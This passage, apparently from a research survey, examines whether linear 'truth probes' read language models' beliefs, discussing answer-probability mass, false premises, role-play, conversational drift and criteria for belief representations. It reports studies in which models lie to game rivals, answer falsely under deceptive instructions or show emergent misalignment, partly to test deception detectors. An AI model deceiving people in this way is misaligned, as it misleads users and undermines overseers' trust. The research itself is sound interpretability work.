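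**Spectral concentration** measures whether the directions along which activations vary most are linear functions of the factor. Truth would probably score low on Ying and colleagues' data, where true and false statements were mixed together along those directions. That wouldn't rule out a belief variable, since a model could rely heavily on a signal that accounts for little of the variation. Variance was also a poor guide to usefulness on Yoo and Skapars' two harder datasets, where the components with the most variance transferred much worse than the ones their search selected.

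**Transfer to new conditions.** Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West, and trained probes to find the positions of people and animals. In a pretrained vision model, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. In an untrained copy, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. The equivalent test for a truth probe is to apply it to a domain or context left out of its training.

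The vision models also show that how easily a probe can decode a factor is a poor guide to its prominence. Across three sizes of one model, positions were easier to decode in the larger versions, but the share of variation they explained fell from 26% to 17%. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that low scores rule out only a representation dominated by the chosen factors, and that high scores don't prove a model has such a representation. A belief variable needn't be dominant, so transfer is the most relevant of the three measures for beliefs.

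### Truth or the model's preferred answer

A direction that is shared across domains may still track something other than truth. Armstrong and colleagues found that one standard way of computing a direction picked up "answer-ness", or whether a piece of text is an answer at all. They had to contrast correct answers with incorrect ones to get a direction useful for telling the two apart.

A more serious alternative is how likely the model is to give an answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is what correctness probes mostly read. Their measure, which they call *mass*, adds up the probabilities of all the replies that reach the same answer, however they are worded:

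mass of answer *A* = sum of *P*(reply) over all replies that give *A*

If 48 of 64 sampled solutions to a maths problem end in "18", the estimated mass of "18" is 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues showed the model the options in different orders, averaged its scores for each answer, and converted the averages into probabilities that add up to 1.

They then trained probes on three kinds of answer pairs. These examples use invented masses:

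| Training pairs | Answer the probe should score higher | Answer it should score lower |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Mercury is closest to the Sun (correct, 0.70) | Neptune is (wrong, 0.02) |
| Conflicting | Canberra is Australia's capital (correct, 0.30) | Sydney is (wrong, 0.60) |
| Wrong answers only | Venus is closest to the Sun (wrong, 0.20) | Neptune is (wrong, 0.02) |

For the first two kinds, the labels marked the correct answer. Yu and colleagues tested four Qwen and Gemma models on school science, social bias and safety questions. Their baseline picked the answer to whose wording the model assigned the highest probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes did better than the baseline when trained on aligned pairs and worse when trained on conflicting pairs.

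The probes trained only on wrong answers never saw a correct one, but still tended to pick correct answers to new questions. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 70% |
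| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 83% |

On the safety questions, the advantage over the baseline was 5 to 15 percentage points. If a signal only marked wrong answers as false, a probe trained on it couldn't rank Venus above Neptune, since both are wrong. The probes must have found a graded signal that places tempting answers between bad ones and good ones.

The comparison with the baseline may make these probes look better than they are. The baseline scored each answer using prompts that left out the alternatives, but the masses used to train the probes came from prompts that included them. It would be fairer to compare the probes with the model's answer when the prompt included all the options.

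#### How far the result goes

The conflicting pairs show that what a probe learns to score as correct depends on whether the model preferred the correct answers in the training data. This separates the model's preferences from the facts but not from its beliefs, because a probe that read the model's beliefs would show the same dependence. For example, if the model thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, a conflicting pair trains the probe to score Canberra, which the model rejects, above Sydney, which it accepts.

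The effect was also weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used each probe to pick one. The probe trained on aligned pairs picked a correct solution for 78.7% of the problems, and the probe trained on conflicting pairs did so for 70.7%. A probe that favoured rare answers would probably have scored much lower than 70.7%. However, picking solutions at random could also have scored quite well if most of the samples were correct.

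Steering gives more direct evidence that these directions follow the model's preferences. Yu and colleagues averaged the differences between activations for correct and wrong answers, using only questions where the model already preferred the correct answer. Adding this direction to Gemma-3-4B's activations on new questions pushed the model further towards whichever answer it already preferred, correct or wrong. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering also had its largest effects where the model was already confident in the correct answer, but it had very little effect where the model preferred the wrong one.

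Yu and colleagues trained and tested their probes within the same dataset, so they didn't test whether one direction for mass works across subjects, as the best truth probes do. If none does, mass can't explain why those truth probes transfer.

#### Likely words and likely answers

In Marks and Tegmark's control with likely text, truth probes worked where likelihood probes failed. This shows that truth probes read more than the probability of the next word, but they might still read only the probability of the model's answer to a question. The two probabilities can differ. "The city of Paris is not in France" is likely text, but the same model might answer "no" nearly every time when asked whether that sentence is true.

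Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether their truth probe was just measuring how believable a claim would have been in a given historical period. They trained a second probe to separate claims that people in that period believed from claims that were false even by the standards of the time. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, which suggests that the truth probe wasn't just measuring believability. This is only moderate evidence, because ordinary cosines can be misleading.

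### Is answer probability a rival to belief?

Suppose a model answers "Mercury" 70% of the time when someone sincerely asks which planet is closest to the Sun. It seems natural to say that the model is about 70% confident in that answer. Philosophers call this degree of belief a *credence*. If mass is a credence, a probe that reads mass has found a graded form of belief, and Yu and colleagues' results don't count against the idea of a belief variable.

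But mass and credence differ in some simple cases, because masses have to add up to 1. A model asked to name a prime number below 10 might say "7" in 90% of its replies and "2" in 1%, while being certain that both are prime. Given only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as options for the capital of Australia, it has to divide all the probability among them, even if it knows that all three are wrong. A probe for credence should score 2 and 7 about equally and give all three cities low scores. A probe for mass should score 7 far above 2 and give at least one city a fairly high score. Yu and colleagues used questions with one correct answer, so their experiments couldn't distinguish between these probes.

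*Inside-Out* (2025) makes a related distinction between how likely a model is to produce an answer and how likely it is to classify that answer as correct when asked. The second is closer to belief, since a model can classify several answers as correct, or none. The paper compares both with an internal probe's score. But each of the probe's training pairs combined a correct answer that was the model's first choice with an incorrect answer sampled more randomly. Most of these pairs are probably aligned in Yu and colleagues' sense, so the probe could have learned to track mass.

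Models may not have a single degree of confidence, either. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness. Another team found that the direction behind stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to that of an accuracy probe. In the paper's own conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe trained on the first turn and then frozen moved with the answer the model kept after the user's next message.

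The difference between probability mass and belief matters most when a model gives an answer it may take to be false. When the reward-trained Gemma model lied to rivals in Jayabahu's game, it presumably put nearly all the probability mass on the false answer, but the mixed probe still read the true bit perfectly. A probe can therefore read something other than probability mass, although the prompt in that game had stated the secret.

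## When the context changes the reading, has the belief changed?

A truth probe can score a statement as true in one conversation and as false in another. There are three possible explanations:

1. The model has changed its mind.
2. The probe reads what the text, or the speaker it depicts, treats as true.
3. The model's belief is the same as before, but the probe no longer reads it correctly.

If the model's belief has changed, the reading should change in response to evidence but not irrelevant text, and the new belief should affect what the model does next. If the probe is tracking the speaker's view, the reading should change when the speaker does, even without new evidence. If the probe no longer detects the belief, its readings may shift without a relevant change in the context, and a better probe should recover the original belief. The second and third explanations can both be true,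 since a probe might track the speaker's view while the model's own view remains readable by another method.

### A false premise

Suppose a user misreads a ticket and tells a model that Maria's flight lands in Osaka at noon, when she is actually flying to Lima. A probe's truth reading for "Maria will be in Japan tonight" then rises from low to high. The new reading is wrong, but nothing available to the model revealed the mistake. If the reading had stayed low, we would have less reason to call it a belief, because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence.

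How far a belief should move depends on what the model already knows. Say the model initially gives a 1% chance that Maria will be in Japan, and that users say such things 500 times as often when they are true as when they are false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 500:

(1/99) × 500 ≈ 5, or a probability of about 83%

Now suppose the user says that Paris is in Japan, to which the model assigns a probability of one in a billion. The same trust in the user would raise that probability only to about one in two million. A large jump in the probe's reading would therefore be hard to explain as a sensible change of belief. The probe might instead be measuring what is assumed in the conversation.

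The model's answers don't show whether its belief has changed, either. If the user asks which currency to take to Paris and the model answers "yen", it may just be going along with the premise that Paris is in Japan. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that a single direction in a model's activations may control whether it answers from the prompt or from prior knowledge. A model with such a direction could answer "yen" without losing the information that Paris is in France.

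A model can also give contradictory answers honestly when the context differs. If two users give it different information, it may tell one that Maria is in Japan and the other that she is in Peru without lying to either. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can mistake this kind of change for deception.

### Relevant and irrelevant premises

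*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how premises affect truth probes in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, each began with a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. It then gave premises labelled "correct" or "incorrect", such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", followed by a proposed answer. The premises were true, so labelling them "incorrect" put a false claim in the prompt.

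These are the average probabilities of truth from one probe on Llama2-7b, which Schouten and colleagues had trained on prompts without premises:

| Proposed answer | Premises labelled correct | Premises labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The false labels moved the readings towards the middle without reversing them, as we would expect from a model that gives some weight to both the prompt and what it learned in training.

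Other results look less like belief. Replacing the premises with random characters moved this probe's readings about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved them about 90% as much. Training a probe on prompts with premises reduced both figures to between 50% and 60%. These figures count movement in either direction, so random scatter inflates them, but random characters still shouldn't change a belief about New York.

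A second set of prompts described pictures that the model couldn't see, so the description was its only evidence. One described four children playing in water, and the statement to judge was that the children were wet. When the description supported the statement, as it did here, a probe trained with premises gave an average of 0.90 if the prompt labelled the description correct and 0.81 if the prompt labelled it incorrect. The probe seems to have responded more to what the description mentioned than to whether the prompt labelled it correct. Part of the effect may come from the dataset, in which the wording of the statement alone gives clues to the right answer.

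Schouten and colleagues also intervened on Llama2-13b, pushing the activations for true premises towards the false end of a probe's direction without changing the text. The readings for right answers fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and those for wrong answers rose. This is evidence that the model uses something along that direction to work out what follows from the premises. But a model could use it to draw inferences from the claims of a text it doesn't believe as well as from its own beliefs.

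### Invented cities and fictional ones

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readings stay the same when what counts as true changes, using 16 models and three subjects. Besides ordinary true and false statements, the tests included statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, and about well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom from *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

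They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the actually true statements it no longer classified as true. They repeated this with the fictional statements.

| Subject | Readings lost after relabelling invented statements | Readings lost after relabelling fictional statements |
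|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medical uses of drugs | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The percentages are shares of all true test statements, including those the first probe missed. The second probe rejected 47% of the true definitions that the first had classified as true.

Dies and colleagues explain the difference by familiarity. Bikini Bottom probably appears many times in the models' training data, and models represent fictional statements rather differently from factual ones. Norminsk never appears in that data, and statements about it produce activations close to those of ordinary statements, both true and false. A probe can therefore move the fictional statements to the "true" side with little effect on how it classifies other statements. To move the invented ones while keeping nearby false statements out, it has to shift its boundary through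 a region that also contains true statements. Group size may have added to the effect, since there were about 3,500 invented definitions and only about 2,500 true ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because there were nearly as many fictional definitions as true ones.

However, only the labels and the probe changed in this experiment. The activations stayed the same, so the 32.7% shows how much a reading can depend on what the researchers choose to count as true, not that any model's beliefs changed.

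In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues did change the context, by putting 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asking the model whether a real statement was true. For city locations, the model stopped answering "true" for 36.3% of the true statements after invented statements and 26.1% after fictional ones. Statements about Norminsk, which does not exist, are not evidence about where Surat is, so these changes are hard to defend as updating on evidence. But the experiment did not include 100 ordinary statements for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the length of the prompt.

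### Asking for the truth, and asking for a lie

A question can change a probe's reading without adding any evidence. Poulis and colleagues compared statements that followed "Is the following correct?" with bare statements. Probes trained on the two formats had low cosine similarity, while probes trained with differently worded questions closely resembled one another.

Probes trained on bare statements also transferred imperfectly to the question format. For plain and negated city facts, performance dropped at a few layers and then recovered. For arithmetic, it dropped sharply at the layers where probes could first read the truth of bare sums. The gap narrowed only in later layers, where probes could also read truth in the question format.

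The question contains no information about cities or sums, so a change of belief is a poor explanation for the changed reading. The question may instead change when and where the model works out whether a statement is correct. A probe fixed at one layer could then miss a judgment the model still makes.

Poulis and colleagues tested whether any extra words would do the same. A string of random words of the same length had little effect. An instruction to read the sentence changed how truth emerged across layers but, unlike the question, it didn't improve transfer from arithmetic to facts. The improvement also depended on the model family. In Gemma models, it appeared mainly in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

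Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 97% under a neutral instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B still answered correctly 92% of the time.

Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the model was supposed to answer "True" or "False", using the activation just before the answer. The probes worked under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions, and they took this as a sign that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained separate probes for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The success of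 the deceptive-instruction probes shows that the activations still distinguish true statements from false ones, but it doesn't show whether the model represents the truth, the planned lie or both.

They also broke the activations down into thousands of more specific features. Between layers 10 and 16 of the Llama model, the average features under deceptive instructions moved far from those under honest instructions, while the neutral and honest averages stayed close together. This doesn't show that beliefs flipped either, because the averages combined true and false statements, and a feature that marked the instruction to lie could have caused much of the shift.

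### Playing a character

A role can change what a model says far more than an ordinary premise does. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with 15 historical characters: ten real people and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote 120 false claims that people of the time believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and 120 that would have seemed false even then. Comparing the two groups shows whether playing a character makes the character's own errors look truer.

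Prompting alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The probe then scored the character's errors higher relative to the other false claims, but still far below true statements. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the probe's scores for the character's errors by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

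Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with two more intensive kinds of training. *Open Character Training* teaches a model from a written description of a character's voice and worldview. The other trains a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and leads to broad bad behaviour called *emergent misalignment*. Emergent misalignment increased false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale. The researchers also had the models assert false claims, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claims.

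| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

The models fine-tuned on answers in character defended 65% of the true claims their characters would have accepted, compared with 14% of the characters' errors, so agreeableness alone doesn't seem to explain why they backed down. They often withdrew an error without dropping the role. This looks more like acting than a change of belief, whereas the other two kinds of training seem to have changed something deeper.

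These conclusions depend on the probe working in a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues had trained it on plain text, so they tested it on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of the Llama model and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. But it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, which undermines several of their secondary results from layer 30. The test also didn't give the model a character to play, so role-play itself might still disrupt the probe.

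Sturgeon and colleagues also worry that the probe may track plausibility. A claim about the aether sounds more scientific than an arbitrary falsehood, and it sounds even more plausible in a conversation with Darwin. In Qwen, adding biographical facts about the right character raised the probe's scores for that character's errors relative to other false claims, while adding facts about other characters did not. This rules out a general effect of adding biography, but a Victorian conversation could still make Victorian errors more likely as text.

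Von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, which leaves open whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when the claims appeared in the model's own turn. Von Klinski and colleagues used answers that models had given in character, and built three tests in which truth conflicts with something else a probe might detect. In one, the prompt assigns the model the role of Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs will score 13 as true. In another, the false answer was the more likely one, and in the third, it was the one that followed a formatting instruction.

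All eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction, passed all three. It was also the best overall at separating correct answers from the characters' false ones. This is good evidence that a probe can still detect what the model would normally say while it plays someone else, and that many earlier probes had missed it. It doesn't show that the new probe detects belief rather than accepted fact, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model normally answered correctly.

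### When a conversation turns the reading around

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" in answer to basic factual questions. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving two examples reversed the probes' readings. They suspected that the probes had learned which answer was appropriate, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data.

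They then tested this sturdier probe after long conversations. In one, the model appeared to claim that it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that wrong answers scored higher. The model's own answers changed too. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy was still 95% on general questions but fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

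The stable readings for general questions show that the probe hadn't stopped working altogether. Several other results suggest that it was following the role:

- When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side being played.
- Replaying a conversation written by a different model had much the same effect as a real one.
- Two science fiction stories, one of them about a language model becoming conscious, had much less effect.
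- After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the readings part of the way back.

If the arguments had changed the model's beliefs, those beliefs should not switch every time the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour role-play as the explanation over a change in the model's knowledge. But they didn't train a probe on topic questions inside the conversations, so we don't know whether a probe could still have read the original judgments. Opposite-day training prepares a probe for cases where every answer reverses, but it may not help when only the answers about chakras do. The consciousness questions are also a poor test of whether a probe tracks truth, since nobody can check whether a model has experiences.

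Two differences might explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change and Lampinen and colleagues found so much. The conversations contained a series of earlier answers that committed the model to a position, while a character prompt only described who was speaking. In addition, one study's probes read the end of a complete claim, while the other's read a one-word answer. The position of a claim within a conversation may also matter. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes transferred quite well to short conversations ending in a lie, but less well when the lie came earlier.

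### Telling the explanations apart

Return to the user who says that Paris is in Japan, and suppose that the probe's reading of this claim has risen. The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Test | The model changed its mind | The probe follows the speaker | The probe lost the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim in the conversation but switch to a speaker who rejects it | Reading stays high | Reading falls | No consistent pattern |
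| End the role or game and ask for practical help with a trip to Paris | Model suggests yen | Model suggests euros, if its own belief persists | Model suggests euros |
| Add irrelevant text | Little change | Little change | Reading may shift |
| Use a new probe, trained in similar conversations where truth and the speaker's view differ | Still reads Paris as being in Japan | Reads Paris as being in France, if the model's own belief persists | Reads Paris as being in France |

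The refitted probe needs training on facts that nobody has disputed in the conversation. If researchers trained it on the disputed claim with the label "false", it might detect only the model's memory of what most people think. Comparing frozen and refitted probes is useful, but a refitted probe can learn the speaker's view if its training examples don't separate that view from the truth.

No single test is enough. A model might suggest euros because it has gone back to its usual way of answering, even if it had accepted the claim a moment earlier. A more convincing test would shift the activations the new probe reads, without changing the text, and check whether the model's travel advice changes along with its answer about where Paris is.

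## What must a representation satisfy to count as one belief representation?

All of these tests rest on assumptions about how beliefs behave, such as that they respond to evidence and guide practical advice. Herrmann and Levinstein develop such assumptions into four criteria for a representation of truth inside a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They define a representation of truth as a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, where the tag helps determine the model's output. All four criteria come in degrees, and the better a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

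### Accuracy

A probe's readings should be mostly correct on statements that the model can be expected to know, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. If the supposed beliefs are often wrong and the mistakes don't affect performance, those beliefs don't help explain it.

Researchers usually test the readings against a set of well-established facts. If the readings are probabilities, they can use the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance from the truth. A reading of 0.9 for a true statement gets a penalty of 0.01, and a reading of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.16.

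Herrmann and Levinstein require true beliefs rather than reasonable ones because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. They see the appeal of requiring reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and still wrong. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with whether it is raining, which the speaker is probably right about, and leave monetary policy for later.

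Accuracy alone is not enough for a representation to count as a belief representation, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that researchers can label, as the negation failures showed.

### Coherence

The readings should be consistent with one another, and the same rule should also work on logical combinations of statements. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Osaka is in Japan" and 0.8 to "Lima is in Peru". The rules of probability then restrict its other readings:

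| Statement | Coherent reading |
|---|---|
| Osaka is not in Japan. | 0.1 |
| Osaka is in Japan and Lima is in Peru. | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Osaka is in Japan or Lima is in Peru. | 0.9 to 1 |

Rephrasing a statement shouldn't change the reading either. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so if their readings differed a lot, we wouldn't know what the model believed.

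Testing coherence doesn't require knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, this test works only if the readings can be interpreted as probabilities. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure or that the probe is bad at telling true from false. Incoherent readings could therefore come from a poorly calibrated probe.

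Many things besides belief are coherent. For example, a consistent novel makes some statements true and their negations false, so a probe for "true in the novel" could pass every test in the table. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar point about label-free probes, but only for negation.

### Use

The model should use the representation as one uses a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation.

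Tests like this are harder to design for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". But the effect of a belief on the model's output depends on the model's goal. More accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would produce very different text. This may be why most experiments only check whether the model labels a statement true or false.

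Use is not sufficient either, since Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text changed the model's labels despite predicting truth poorly.

A direction that a probe can read accurately may also have little effect on the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used TruthfulQA to compare directions for truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction for reading truthfulness was not the best one for steering the model. Ying and colleagues' general direction had the same weakness. If one direction meets the accuracy criterion and a different one meets the use criterion, we haven't yet found a representation that meets both.

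### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes criteria for when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular. She calls them *information*, *use* and *misrepresentation*, and gives a test for each.

**Information.** The activations carry information about a property if a probe can predict it on new examples. In symbols, with *Z* for the property and *h* for the activations,

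*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half of the statements are true, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about truth. A probe with an error of 1 bit shows only that they carry at least zero bits, so a failed probe may have missed a variable that is there.

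**Use.** Researchers should edit the activations so that every method the rest of the model might plausibly use to read the property works less well, while other properties stay nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, after "The man with the children", removing the subject's number should make "is" and "are" similarly likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else. Likewise, removing the truth value of "Paris is in France" should make "TRUE" and "FALSE" similarly likely answers, but the activations should still represent that the sentence is about Paris.

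**Misrepresentation.** It should be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property, and correcting them should improve the output. This excludes some simple accounts of carrying information, such as the philosopher Fred Dretske's. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, he held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for error.

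Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that can tag a sentence as true can also tag a false sentence as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion too. But testing for misrepresentation is useful here because a model's beliefs differ from the truth when it is mistaken. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital. If a probe reads the model's beliefs, pushing the activation for that claim towards "false" should improve the model's answer. If the probe instead recognises accepted facts, it should already score the claim as false, leaving nothing to correct.

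Harding's criteria are relative to a task, and none of them requires the same representation to work for different subjects. If a model had one truth signal for cities and a separate one for sums, each signal could meet all the criteria. *Representation in large language models* objects that defining the criteria relative to a task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. Uniformity adds the generality that a single belief representation must have.

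### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the same decoding rule to work across subjects. It can range from one direction at one layer marking truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a subject as narrow as city locations. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between.

Their main reason for requiring uniformity is practical, since a probe is most useful on subjects where we don't know the answer. Saying that the model had a representation of truth wouldn't be much use if every new sentence needed its own decoding rule. They therefore call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement, and think it is the one most likely to change as methods improve.

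Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement counts a direction that indicates truth for some subjects and falsehood for others as two decoding rules, but it allows beliefs to be stored at different layers. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex statements worked better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to judge *A* and *B* before it can judge "*A* and *B*". If a theory predicted which layer to read for each new sentence, and the method worked across many subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would call the representation highly uniform.

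A researcher could follow the rule "Reverse the sign for arithmetic" as easily as "Read conjunctions four layers later," so it isn't obvious why signs and layers should be treated differently. In either case, we seem to need a rule, known in advance, for reading new statements. Suppose we know only that the sign is positive for cities and negative for sums, and we want to read a model's representation of claims about a job candidate. Without a theory of when the sign reverses, we can't tell whether a high score means that the model represents the claims as true or as false. If the sign always reversed after the word "not", though, we could read it correctly on any subject.

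Another reason to be strict about signs concerns the model itself. Harding argues that what matters is how the rest of the model uses an activation. If a high value means "true" for cities and "false" for sums, any later layer that uses the value must also take the subject into account. The value then marks a combination of truth and subject, much as Jayabahu's prescribed answer combined the secret bit with the user's role. A change of layer doesn't have this effect, because a high value can mean "true" in whichever layer it appears.

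This suggests a less pragmatic version of uniformity, in which the rest of the model, and not just the researcher, decodes truth the same way for every topic. Marks and Tegmark came close to testing this when they intervened along a direction found from city statements and changed how a model labelled translations.

A single belief representation, in the sense used here, must work across contexts as well as subjects, so a direction that is perfectly uniform across subjects in short factual prompts could still fail in other contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, although they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation.

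### Could any result count against it?

If the meaning of uniformity depends on the methods available, someone who claims that a model has a single belief representation can respond to every failed probe by saying that a better method would have worked. The claim would then be impossible to refute.

The objection succeeds if the claim is only that some decoding rule exists. With no limit on complexity, the rule could include a copy of the rest of the language model and prompt it with "Is this true?" The rule would then work wherever the model answers correctly, however scattered the information about truth was. A large enough decoder could even identify the statement the model was reading and supply the answer from its own training.

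Narrower claims can be tested if they meet three conditions.

**The rule is fixed before testing.** This covers the layer, the token and the sign, as well as any procedure for choosing among them. Even a few free choices can make noise look like truth. Suppose a probe only guesses, and researchers pick the sign with the best accuracy for each subject after seeing the answers. The last column lets them pick the best of 32 layers as well:

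| Statements per subject | Average accuracy with the best sign | With the best sign and layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 85% |
| 20 | 59% | 76% |
| 100 | 54% | 62% |

These figures treat the guesses at different layers as independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation from choosing a layer would be smaller. A rule may still use different layers or signs for different statements, as long as it chooses them by something like grammar and not by the answer.

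Harding suggests that a probe is a plausible stand-in for the way the rest of the model reads its activations only if it is linear and no smaller probe of the same kind does as well. She treats both conditions as provisional because we don't know how models read their activations. A truth variable that only a non-linear probe could read would fail the first condition, but researchers could then state in advance how complex a probe they would allow.

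**The rule must work on subjects left out of its training.** Without this requirement, a probe trained on several subjects together can succeed by adding up one signal per subject, as the examples with separate signals showed.

Several results so far break these conditions. Burns et al. and Orgad et al. both used test results to choose the sign, and Yoo and Skapars's best results relied on test labels. These choices may have been sensible for other purposes, but they weaken the results as evidence for uniformity.

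A probe's failure can also be informative when the class of rules is limited. If we train a linear probe on the full stop at a given layer, using plenty of examples from all the subjects together, and it still does badly on some subjects, then probably no linear rule at that position and layer reads truth in every subject. Poulis and colleagues' probes for counting over five cities were mediocre even when trained on that task, so a linear rule of this kind probably can't read the truth of those statements well, if the model judges them at all.

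A defender could then propose a more complex rule, which is sometimes the right response. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a reasoning model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing out its reasoning. Linear probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance at any layer or position. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded in the later layers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Attention probes trained on MMLU also worked on a separate set of difficult science questions, and further training on 20 of those questions barely improved them.

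Although this test involved predicting answers rather than reading truth, it shows how a more flexible rule can justify its extra complexity. The probes learned where to look using one set of questions, and the same procedure then worked on another set. If every new rule for reading truth needed another exception for each new subject, we would have good reason to give up on a single representation, even if nobody could prove that no rule existed.

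### All four criteria together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the outputs of single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer adds to. Most truth probes use the residual stream.

Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use criterion. Mendozza and Søgaard assessed coherence with calibrated probes and tests across datasets, and the results were moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, which they count as uniformity.

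Training on pooled domains can either isolate a shared component or add up separate signals, so the uniformity result is ambiguous. It supports a single representation only to the extent that the direction also works in domains left out of training. The coherence result is also ambiguous, because transfer between datasets is evidence about logical consistency only when their statements are logically related.

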